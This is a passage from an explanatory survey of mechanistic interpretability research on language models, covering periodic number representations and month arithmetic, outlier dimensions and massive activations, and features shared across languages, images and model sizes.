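The evidence for the circles is strong, but it does not show how the model adds. If a model represents every number as a helix, it will presumably represent the answer as one too, whichever method it used to add. The Pizza algorithm also begins with points on circles and ends with a representation of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the toy network, but they could not isolate that step. They also found that the helix for $a+b$ has less influence in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

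The helix is an incomplete account of how the models represent numbers. It did worse than the nine main directions of variation on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. This may explain part of the disagreement with Nikankin and colleagues, who studied multiplication and division as well as addition and regard periodic features as a partial view of the mechanism.

### How circles and heuristics fit together

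The two accounts overlap, because a neuron that follows a heuristic can also be periodic. A neuron that is active for even answers has a period of 2, and one that responds to a single last digit has a period of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found periodic neurons in GPT-J. The activity of the most important ones rises and falls with $a$, $b$ or $a+b$, mostly with the periods of the helix. Neurons that respond to a range of answers, such as 150 to 180, could be reading the linear part of the helix or the circle with the longest period.

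Researchers still disagree about how organised the addition mechanism is. It could be a bag of heuristics, a collection of rules that happen to agree on the right answer, or the Clock, a fixed procedure in which each part has a specific role. Beckmann and Queloz argue more generally that language models combine shallow heuristics with more principled mechanisms, so a model could also use both to add.

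Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find a mixture of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a sum such as 36 + 59, one path through the model estimates the size of the answer, while a parallel path determines its last digit. The second path uses features that act like entries in an addition table. One is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. If the estimate is off by less than 5, only one number ending in 5 is close enough to it, so the model can combine the two results to get 95.

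Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, so this model does perform modular addition, apparently by looking up the answer rather than by rotation. But the method could exaggerate how much the process resembles a lookup table, because the training penalty on active features might lead a transcoder to represent a smooth rotation as a long list of separate cases.

### Six months after August

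Adding months is closer to the toy task than ordinary addition is, because the result wraps around at a fixed number. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether a pretrained model, Llama-3.1-8B, has learned the toy algorithm, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82% of the month questions correctly, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions.

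There was good reason to expect the toy algorithm in Llama-3.1-8B, because the model represents the months in order as points on a circle at the token where the month appears. To find the month six months after August, it could start at August and move halfway round the circle, without computing 8 + 6 = 14. Alternatively, it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February.

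Feucht and colleagues first had to find where the model combines the two inputs. They used a refined form of activation patching that replaces only part of an activation vector. A training procedure searches for a few directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, that carry a particular piece of information, such as the month in the question. The patch then changes the original vector $h_o$ only along those directions, using the vector $h_c$ from another prompt:

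$$h = h_o + R(R^T h_c - R^T h_o)$$

For calculations with months, eight directions in the 4,096-dimensional space were enough. Patching the starting month at the last token just before the layer 18 MLP changed the answer as predicted in over 95% of cases. Just after that MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, while patching the resulting month began to work. This single MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs. The pattern was much the same for weekdays, hours and plain addition.

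They then patched between different tasks, which gives the two hypotheses a chance to fail:

| Test | If the model moves round a circle of months | If it adds first and converts later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from "six months after August" into a plain sum | No reason to expect 14 | The model answers 14 | The predicted sum in over 60% of cases, never a month |
| Patch from "6+8=" into a question about months | No reason to expect February | The model answers February | The predicted month about as often as the model normally answers correctly |
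| Compare questions with totals of 9 and 21, both September | The same result inside the model | Different results | Different numbers after patching |
| Look for a circle of months at the last token in layer 18 | Present | Absent | No reliable sign of one until layers 22 to 25 |

The third test is especially hard to reconcile with a circle of months, because 9 and 21 are the same point on that circle. The fourth test is weaker evidence, since a search for a circle can miss one that has an unexpected form.

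The model probably uses these directions in its normal computation, although the training procedure looks for directions that make patches work and could find some that the model doesn't normally use. Feucht and colleagues trained the directions for each task separately, and never trained them to convert a month into a number. A patch from August would therefore be very unlikely to produce 14 if the directions were unrelated to how the model normally works.

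Patching also shows that Llama-3.1-8B sometimes adds correctly but fails to convert the total into a month. It gets some questions with long offsets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", where the total is 30 and the answer is June. When Feucht and colleagues patched from these questions into plain addition, the model gave the correct total in 63% of cases. Its errors on short offsets fit this explanation too, since most occur when the answer passes the end of the year. In the toy network, wrapping around takes no extra step, because a full turn brings the angle back to where it started.

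### The neurons that do the adding

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in the MLP instead left accuracy at 86%. Of the 28 neurons, 16 are also important for months, 15 for weekdays and nearly all for hours.

Each neuron has a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. None has a period of 12 for months or 7 for weekdays. One neuron with period 10 responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June, and is also active for seventeen hours after 16:00. For the sum 18 + 4, the neurons with period 10 together produce a vector pointing to 2, the last digit of 22, and those with period 2 produce one pointing to "even". Removing the two neurons with period 2 shifted some of the model's probability from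 the right month to its neighbours.

The periods may also explain an odd result of the patching experiments. When Feucht and colleagues patched from a question about months into a sum, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same position on every circle, and the model needs other information about size to tell them apart. Feucht and colleagues suggest that it doesn't represent the hundreds when it answers questions about months, because the totals are always small.

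These neurons help show how heuristics relate to circles, at least in this model. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs computes two separate values from its input and multiplies them. In one of the neurons with period 5, the first value is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is high when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The product is high only when both conditions hold, so the neuron acts as the entry 0 + 1 = 1 in an addition table modulo 5. Nikankin and colleagues could fairly call this a heuristic, but the outputs of several such neurons add up to a position on a circle, so the heuristics are not just an unordered bag. About 17 of the 28 neurons keep the two inputs separate in this way on questions about months, weekdays and hours, while every neuron mixes them on plain sums.

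Feucht and colleagues also changed the model's answers by moving its activations along these circles. They had found the circles using only plain sums, but the same method changed the total in "four months after March" from 7 to 6, so the model answered June instead of July. This is good evidence that the months task uses the decimal circles. But they had to make the intervention ten times as strong as the normal signal, which suggests other parts of the representation matter too.

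### What carries over from the toy network

The periodic representation of numbers carries over from toy models to pretrained language models. Nanda and colleagues' one-layer network and all three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's language models represent numbers on circles, and the models depend on these circles for addition. But the periods in the language models come from decimal notation, and in questions about months they don't match the 12-month cycle.

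In Llama-3.1-8B, the toy network's complete algorithm does not transfer to adding months, the task most like its own. The model first adds the numbers without accounting for the year having 12 months, then corrects the result. It is less clear whether the model uses the middle step of the Clock, multiplying signals from the two inputs to add their angles, on the decimal circles. The neurons that multiply two readings suggest something similar. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only this model and caution against assuming that others work the same way. They also didn't analyse how the model turns 14 into February.

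The difference in training between the toy network and Llama is probably more important than the difference in size. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on 113 symbols with no digits in them, and wrapping around at 113 was the only structure to learn. Ordinary text contains many decimal numbers and far fewer questions about what month it will be in half a year. A model trained on it can answer those questions with the adder it must learn anyway for decimal numbers. If size were the main factor, one might expect Llama to have a special mechanism for months, since a larger model has more room for one.

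Gould and colleagues found similar evidence in Pythia-1.4B, which is less than a fifth of the size of Llama-3.1-8B. Its successor heads, which move one step along a sequence, use features for the last digit of a number, and the feature for 2 is also active for "February". This evidence is limited because the features worked less well for months than for numbers, and finding the next item in a sequence is easier than adding.

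Model size may also matter. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, a network's width helped determine which algorithm it learned. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that language models of different sizes may add differently. They also point out that how a model splits numbers into tokens must affect how it adds. Gemma-2-9B treats every digit as a separate token, so it needs extra steps to combine them.

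Two experiments would distinguish between the explanations. One is to train a network with billions of parameters on modular addition alone and check whether it still learns the Clock or the Pizza. The other is to repeat the patching tests on small models trained on ordinary text, such as the Pythia family. The second would be difficult because the smallest models may not answer enough of the questions about months correctly for researchers to study how they do it. Even Llama-3.1-8B gets nearly a fifth of the easier ones wrong.

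## Do outlier dimensions and massive activations appear only in larger models?

Outlier dimensions and massive activations both occur in models with well under a billion parameters, though they are usually weaker there and may not meet the standard definitions. An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream that is unusually large at many or most tokens. A massive activation is a very large value at one coordinate and very few tokens, often only the first. Research on outliers moved from large models to small ones, the reverse of the order for induction heads and the Clock algorithm. Outliers became well known in 2022 because they caused an engineering problem in models with billions of parameters, and an influential paper reported that they spread abruptly through the whole network at about 6.7 billion parameters.

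### How one large value ruins 8-bit rounding

Models usually store each number in 16 or 32 bits. Rounding to 8 bits, which engineers call quantisation, halves the memory a 16-bit model needs but leaves only about 250 possible values. A common method maps every number $x$ in a list to a whole number between −127 and 127:

$$x_{\text{int8}} = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{127\,x}{\max |x|}\right)$$

The largest number in the list sets the scale for all the others. Suppose the list is 0.10, −0.40, 0.80 and 1.27. The method stores 10, −40, 80 and 127, and dividing by 100 recovers the original numbers exactly. If the list also contains a 60, the multiplier drops from 100 to about 2.1:

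| Original number | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored as | 0 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 127 |
| Recovered as | 0 | −0.47 | 0.94 | 1.42 | 60 |

The smallest number has vanished, and the next three are off by 12 to 18%.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, measured the damage in five Meta models using perplexity, the exponential of the loss (lower is better). Their method, also called LLM.int8(), keeps any dimension with a value of 6 or more in 16 bits. It rounds everything else, over 99.9% of the values, with a separate scale for each token and each column of weights.

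| Parameters | Full precision | Simple 8-bit rounding | LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 87.76 | 25.83 |
| 1.3 billion | 15.91 | 16.55 | 15.93 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 12.45 |

After simple rounding, the 13-billion-parameter model predicts text worse than the 1.3-billion one. The smallest model's predictions degrade even more, so rounding can also fail in small models, though the cause seems to be different. A finer rounding method that gave outliers no special treatment brought the smallest model back to a perplexity of 25.72, almost its original level. The largest model recovered only to 13.47 with that method and needed separate treatment for its outliers.

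### The jump at 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers and colleagues count a dimension as an outlier if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. They applied this definition to ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions rose from 35% to 75%. The typical size of the largest outlier also rose sharply.

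In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produces about 150,000 outlier values, all in six dimensions. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%.

There is strong evidence that outliers are important, but not that there is a threshold at 6.7 billion parameters. The 6-billion-parameter model in this set is EleutherAI's GPT-J, and the 6.7-billion-parameter one is Meta's. They also differ in training data and software, so the jump could easily come from differences between developers rather than size. Dettmers and colleagues deliberately mixed model families to make sure that outliers were not a software bug, which was sensible but makes it harder to isolate the effect of size.

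The jump also disappears when Dettmers and colleagues order the same models by perplexity. As perplexity falls, outliers spread smoothly through the layers and the number of outlier dimensions rises steadily, though it does not rise steadily with the number of parameters. Perplexity depends on the amount and quality of the training data as well as on model size, and they conclude that size is only one of several factors.

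Even the smallest model in the set, with 125 million parameters, has an outlier dimension. Dettmers and colleagues chose their thresholds so that it would have exactly one. They report that in small models, large values appear in some layers on some texts, whereas in large models a dimension is an outlier in nearly every layer or in none. By this description, outliers are more consistent in larger models but also occur in small ones.

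Earlier work had already found outlier dimensions in small models. *BERT Busters*, published by Kovaleva and colleagues in 2021, described them in the BERT family, whose two standard models have 110 and 340 million parameters. A transformer therefore doesn't need billions of parameters to have outlier dimensions. However, BERT is not a smaller version of the models that Dettmers and colleagues studied, because it fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one.

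### Training settings can prevent outliers

Large models can also lack the usual outliers if developers train them differently. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) summarises two such results. Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of quantization at scale*, found that outlier dimensions depend on training conditions and are not an inherent product of size. Park and colleagues (2025) set out to avoid outliers by replacing Adam, the standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens without the usual outliers.

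The optimiser is a plausible cause because the transformer has a rotational symmetry. Rotating all the vectors in the residual stream, and adjusting the weights to match, would leave the network's computation nearly unchanged, so little in the architecture explains why large values line up with single coordinates instead of pointing in a diagonal direction. Adam breaks this symmetry because it scales the update for each parameter separately. McClendon and colleagues report that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested other possible causes and ruled out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision. Kovaleva and colleagues had attributed the outliers in BERT to layer normalisation, and it isn't clear whether the two accounts conflict or whether BERT is different.

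Park and colleagues' model shows that a model can learn from a huge amount of text without developing outliers, though it is well below 6.7 billion parameters and does not prove that a much larger model could do the same. Dettmers and colleagues' smooth curve of outliers against perplexity therefore describes models with similar training and does not mean that better models must have more outliers.

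### Outlier dimensions that favour frequent words

Outlier dimensions can make common words a model's default guess. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They ran each model on 50,000 passages and called a dimension an outlier if its median value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 such dimensions out of several thousand. Most of them are not outliers in earlier layers, so this is a somewhat different group from the one Dettmers and colleagues counted.

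In Pythia-12B, setting the 36 outlier dimensions to zero lowered next-token prediction accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When Macocco and colleagues instead kept only these 36 dimensions, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. It was still right 4.7% of the time, since "the" and "a" together are the correct answer in 7.5% of cases. The other 5,084 dimensions can outweigh this default toward common words when a rarer word fits the context.

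Five of the eight models follow this pattern. OPT-13B and Gemma 9B lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy without their outlier dimensions. The 12-billion-parameter Stable LM lost 19 points, but its outlier dimensions did not favour frequent words. Since these three exceptions are similar in size to the other models, parameter count probably does not determine what outlier dimensions do.

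There is little evidence about this function in small models. Macocco and colleagues cite work on BERT by Puccetti and colleagues (2022), who saw the opposite effect: frequent words became more common after they removed the extreme dimensions. However, the two groups used different definitions and different kinds of model. Repeating the experiment on the smaller Pythia models would be a straightforward way to test whether the function appears in small models.

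### Massive activations are a different phenomenon

Some models also contain a few activations far larger than any in an outlier dimension. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the four largest magnitudes were about 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2. All four were in the same two coordinates, two at the first token and two at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has massive activations.

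Massive activations also vary little with the text. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. These activations appear suddenly in the output of layer 2, stay almost constant through the middle of the network and shrink in the last few layers.

Sun and colleagues checked whether the coordinates with massive activations were just the most extreme outlier dimensions. Using a slightly stricter version of Dettmers and colleagues' definition, they found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which contained a massive activation. This is not very surprising, because a coordinate that is huge at one or two tokens out of thousands will fail a test that requires large values at 6% of tokens. Still, evidence about one phenomenon does not necessarily apply to the other.

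LLaMA2-7B depends on having its massive activations, but not on their exact values. When Sun and colleagues set the four activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, the model's perplexity became effectively infinite, and its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they replaced the activations with their averages, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47 and accuracy hardly changed. The massive activations therefore act as a bias, a constant that does not depend on the input.

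### How massive activations create attention sinks

The constant matters mainly because of attention. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so the head must attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. Much of this spare attention goes to the first token, making it what researchers call an attention sink. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it and every training text has one.

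A massive activation helps because of layer normalisation, which rescales a token's vector before each layer uses it. At the first token, the massive values outweigh everything else in the vector, so the rescaled vector is nearly the same in every text. The token's key vector is then nearly constant too, and the model can learn queries that match it by default.

In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the raw attention scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while the scores for tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. This small difference is enough to concentrate attention on those tokens. For example, if 50 ordinary tokens score −5 each and the first token scores 1, the softmax gives the first token 89% of the attention. What an attention head copies from that token is also nearly constant, so the head adds about the same vector every time, which is close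 to doing nothing.

If massive activations exist to provide this constant, a model that already has one should not develop them. Sun and colleagues tested this by training models with extra learned vectors in their attention to supply the constant, and massive activations did not appear. The models were small versions of GPT-2, but the result fits what the team observed in much larger ones.

The later layers remove the constant. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, report that an early MLP in Llama 3.1 8B writes a value of about −300 at the first token, and the last layer writes about +300 to the same coordinate.

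### Massive activations in models of different sizes

The same paper gives values for five models, and their order has little to do with model size. Raman and colleagues call one model only "GPT-2", but the affected coordinate, 1591, exists only in GPT-2 XL. The last two columns show perplexity on Wikipedia text before and after the researchers zeroed the massive activations where the MLP writes them to the residual stream.

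| Model | Parameters | Largest early value | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 450 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 328 | 5.6 | Over 1 million |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 9,057 | 6.5 | About 72,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 301 | 6.9 | About 22,000 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 13 billion | 1,211 | 4.4 | Over 1 million |

GPT-2 XL has larger massive activations than Llama 3.1 8B, and those in Qwen2.5 7B are 30 times as large as those in a Llama model of almost the same size. Their importance might change with scale, since the smallest model, GPT-2, is the only one that works almost as well without them. But GPT-2 is also the oldest design in the table and has a different kind of MLP, and one model isn't enough to tell whether scale or design explains the difference.

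Raman and colleagues also removed the large values one step earlier, before the MLP's last matrix. This should stop the massive activations from forming, but perplexity changed only slightly in most models, which is hard to reconcile with this table. Either some massive activations still formed, or the models depend on them less than the first experiment suggests.

Sun and colleagues' fixed cutoff of 100 can miss massive activations in models below a billion parameters because, as McClendon and colleagues point out, smaller models show the same pattern at lower values. McClendon and colleagues instead compared the largest value at the sink token with the median, and found that this ratio increases with size across the Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Since these models share their training data, this is the best evidence that size itself affects how far the largest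 value stands out, although the smallest models already show the pattern.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters and reported that the outliers get stronger with scale, but the measurements only partly support this. The same coordinate was the largest in 92% of layers in the standard 290-million model, compared with 54% in the 160-million model. But the ratio between the largest coordinate and the median one, averaged over tokens, fell from 34 to 28. The larger model also had worse perplexity, about 56 compared with 41, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training. In that model, the largest coordinate was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so by the usual definitions it is an outlier dimension and not a massive activation.

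Vemula's main experiment is more informative. It tests whether massive activations are a by-product of using one residual stream for both working space and the final answer. Vemula gave the model a second stream that layers can add to but not overwrite, and computed the output from that stream alone. An outlier appeared there too. It was smaller than in a standard model, but 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average. A stronger penalty on writing to the stream raised this ratio to 4.7.

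Vemula takes this as evidence that models need massive activations, but comparison with another of the trained models suggests that, at least at 290 million parameters, a model can do equally well with much weaker outliers. In that model, each head rescales its queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them. This cut the outlier ratio from 28 to 7 and left no concentration at the first token, while perplexity stayed within the same narrow range.

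### How they grow during training

Massive activations gradually become concentrated in a few coordinates during training. McClendon and colleagues tracked this in the published checkpoints of Pythia-410M. The three coordinates that are largest at the end of training were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the squared length of the vector at the sink token rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end, mainly because the other coordinates shrank.

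A model of fixed size can therefore go from many moderately large coordinates to a few isolated ones with longer training alone. McClendon and colleagues' own models, with 51 to 380 million parameters, were trained on far fewer tokens and stayed at the earlier stage. Anyone who compared them with a fully trained larger model might mistake the difference for an effect of size.

Two training settings have a large influence on how big the values get. The weights $w$ that write to a coordinate change at every step by roughly

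$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\tilde{g} + \lambda w)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\tilde{g}$ is the gradient after Adam has rescaled it, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. The weights grow as long as the gradient pushes them outwards harder than weight decay pulls them back. In Pythia, the raw gradients are about a hundred times too weak to do this. But Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, which amplifies gradients that are small but persistent, and after that the largest coordinates can hold out against weight decay.

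Weight decay limits how large massive activations grow. In small training runs, their peak size was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient, so quadrupling weight decay roughly halves the peak. Without weight decay, the values did not peak in the time that McClendon and colleagues observed. Models of the same size trained with different weight decay should therefore have massive activations of different sizes.

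Chance determines which coordinates become outliers. McClendon and colleagues examined three versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random seed, and no coordinate was among the top three in more than one of them. Since outlier locations don't carry over even between models of the same size and design, there is no reason to expect them to carry over to larger ones.

### Why one survey found only modest values in Llama 3 8B

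Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, surveyed 25 models and found activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but a maximum of only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Raman and colleagues' value of about 300 for Llama 3.1 8B contradicts the implication that an 8-billion-parameter model lacks massive activations while one a fifth of its size has them.

The discrepancy probably arises from which tokens the survey covered. Li and Subramani wanted to know how models represent words, so they recorded activations only at certain nouns, verbs and adjectives. Llama 3's first token, where Raman and colleagues found the massive activations, is normally a special start marker, which the survey would never have recorded. Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia normally get no such marker, so the first word of a sentence can be the first token. These are the three families in which the survey found very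 large values.

This explanation is inferred from how the data were collected, and it may not cover every case. The survey found equally small values in OLMo-2-7B, which may really have weak massive activations or none. The families also differ for other reasons, since Llama's values are much smaller than Qwen's even at the first token.

### How outliers mislead interpretability methods

The difference between the two Llama results shows how much a measurement can depend on whether it includes a single token. Several common methods have this problem, and outlier dimensions cause a similar problem at every token.

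A single outlier coordinate can distort cosine similarity. Two unrelated vectors with 4,096 coordinates of typical size 1 have a similarity close to 0. If both also have a 64 in the same coordinate, their similarity rises to about 0.5, and if they have a 1,000 there, it is above 0.99, even though they are still unrelated in every other coordinate. Because outliers tend to stand out more as models grow, a researcher who compares average similarities across sizes could conclude that larger models represent different words more similarly, when only one coordinate has changed.

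Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most, often so that researchers can study these and ignore the rest. Li and Subramani found that one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90% of the variation in the middle layers of models with very large activation values, while it took hundreds in the sampled models without such values. The remaining directions still carried a lot of information, though. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear classifier could identify a word's grammatical form, such as singular or plural, with 96% accuracy, about as well as in Llama 3 8B. A researcher who kept only the top two directions would probably have lost most of this information.

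Vector lengths can mislead in the same way. At the sink token in Pythia-410M, three coordinates determine almost all of the length. This also affects methods that measure reconstruction quality by squared error, as sparse autoencoders typically do. A reconstruction of that token could get only these three coordinates right and still account for 99% of the vector's squared length.

Ablation results depend on what researchers substitute for the original value. If they set an early MLP's output to zero at the first token, they may remove a massive activation, and the model will then fail at almost any task. The MLP would seem essential to whatever behaviour they were studying. Replacing the output with its average avoids this mistake because it preserves the massive activation, which is nearly constant across inputs.

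Leaving the first token out of averages and comparisons solves much of the problem with massive activations, but not in models like LLaMA2-7B that also have massive activations at full stops or line breaks. Outlier dimensions are large at most tokens, so they need a different fix. Researchers can rescale every coordinate to the same typical size before comparing vectors, or report results with and without the few largest coordinates.

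## Do larger models hold more abstract features, shared across languages and images?

Larger models probably share more features across languages than smaller ones do, though few researchers have compared sizes directly. Larger models also seem to represent the truth of a statement more generally. But models with only about 1 billion parameters already have features that many languages share, and a model's training data can matter more than its size.

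In this section, a feature is more abstract if it responds to the same meaning in more forms, such as different wordings, different languages, or both text and pictures. For example, a feature that is active only on the word "dog" is less abstract than one that is also active on "chien" and a photograph of a dog.

### Measuring overlap between languages

Lindsey and colleagues measured this kind of abstraction with the same learned features that they use for attribution graphs. They collected paragraphs on many topics, along with French and Chinese translations that Claude had written. For each text and each layer of the model, they recorded the set of features that were active anywhere in the text. If $A$ is the set for a paragraph and $B$ is the set for its translation, their overlap is

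$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

or the number of features active in both texts, divided by the number active in at least one. Suppose an English paragraph activates 60 features and its French translation activates 50, and 40 of these are the same. The two texts activate 70 different features between them, so the overlap is 40/70, or 0.57.

Some overlap does not reflect shared meaning, because a feature for full stops will be active in almost any two paragraphs. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If an unrelated French paragraph activates 50 features and shares 10 with the English one, the overlap is 10/100, or 0.10, and the gap between 0.57 and 0.10 is the evidence for shared meaning.

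Other measures count only the features that matter for a task. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) trains a classifier in each language and checks how many of their 20 most useful features the classifiers share. This result can differ from a measure that counts all features, because two languages can share most of their features but not the ones the task depends on.

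### Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model

Lindsey and colleagues found that the first and last layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku are highly language-specific, while features in the middle layers are more likely to respond to both a text and its translation. This makes sense, since the model has to read and write words in a particular language, but much of the processing in between can use their meaning.

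They also ran the test on a smaller model, where the overlap was lower. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features between languages as the smaller model does. The increase in overlap was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. That is better evidence of abstraction than an increase for English and French, because a feature for a string of letters could be active on both "capital" and "capitale".

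The comparison covers only two models, and Anthropic gives neither model's parameter count. The two models probably also differ in their training data, and a larger share of Chinese text could raise the overlap without any change in model size. The size of the feature dictionaries could also affect the measured overlap. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found that rarer concepts get their own feature only in larger dictionaries. A small dictionary might therefore lack features for specifically Chinese expressions, making the overlap look larger than it is. A large one might split a general feature into an English and a Chinese version, making the overlap look smaller.

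### The opposite of "small" in three languages

High overlap doesn't prove that the model uses the shared features. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether it does with three prompts that ask for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the attribution graphs, features for the idea of an opposite combine with features for smallness to promote features for largeness. Separate features represent the language and select the right word.

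They then replaced one part of the computation at a time:

| What they replaced | What they put in its place | What the model then answered |
|---|---|---|
| The operation, "opposite" | Features for synonyms, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the question |
| The word it applies to, "small" | Features for heat, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the question |
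| The language | Features that indicate a different language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The first two swaps are good evidence for shared features because the replacements came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. The synonym features had to be six times as strong as in the prompt they came from, which is well outside the normal range. However, they began to dominate at about four times the normal strength in every language, as one would expect if the three circuits are similar.

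The circuits differ across the three prompts. Of the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. The graphs also can't show how the "opposite" features lead from "small" to "large", because that step works by changing where attention heads attend.

The "opposite" features encode a task, like the function vectors in much smaller models. The new finding is that one such representation works in several languages. These experiments don't test how large a model has to be to share a representation this way.

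### Features that respond to images

Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature is most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every example they show, this feature had the highest average activity of any feature. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, even though the autoencoder had been trained only on activations from text.

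Templeton and colleagues' result shows that Claude represents the bridge similarly in pictures and in text. Claude had already learned to process images when they studied it, so the result is not evidence that a model can acquire visual features from text alone.

Other features are abstract in a different way. One responds to bugs in Python, C and Scheme code, including misspelled variables and division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When Templeton and colleagues set this feature to three times its maximum on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it strongly negative on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. They contrast such features with those of the one-layer transformer Anthropic had studied earlier, which mostly reflected shallow patterns, such as which nouns tend to follow "the"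 in a text about biology.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, argues that the feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" is irrelevant to the bridge most of the time it is active. Templeton and colleagues agree that features become less specific at low activity, and this one responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They argue that strong activations matter most for the model's behaviour, and nearly all of those refer to the bridge. They also found it hard to measure how reliably a feature responds when its concept appears. This gap is more serious for a claim about abstraction, because a feature could respond to the bridge in six languages and miss it in ten others.

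Features that respond to both words and pictures predate Claude and don't require an especially large model. In 2021, Goh and colleagues described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, a family of models with under a billion parameters that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and pictures of the word "spider". These neurons were in the part of CLIP that processes images, so the words had to appear in a picture. The features in Claude also respond to ordinary text.

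### A direction for true statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compare an abstract feature across model sizes in the most detail. They studied the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 and asked whether each has one direction that separates true statements from false ones, whatever the statements are about. Their datasets include sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". They kept the statements simple to make it less likely that a failure came from the model not knowing whether a statement was true.

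First, they used activation patching to find where the models store this information. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models stored it at the end of the statement, particularly at the full stop. The 70-billion-parameter model did the same for statements about cities, but not for those about Spanish words.

They then plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most. Statements with "larger than" and "smaller than" gave a different picture at each size:

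- In the 7-billion model, statements clustered by superficial properties, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".
- In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for the two kinds of statement.
- In the 70-billion model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

A direction for "the first number is bigger" would produce the middle result, because it would point towards true statements when the sentence contains "larger than" and towards false ones when it contains "smaller than". The 70-billion-parameter model's direction is more abstract because it points towards true statements with either phrase.

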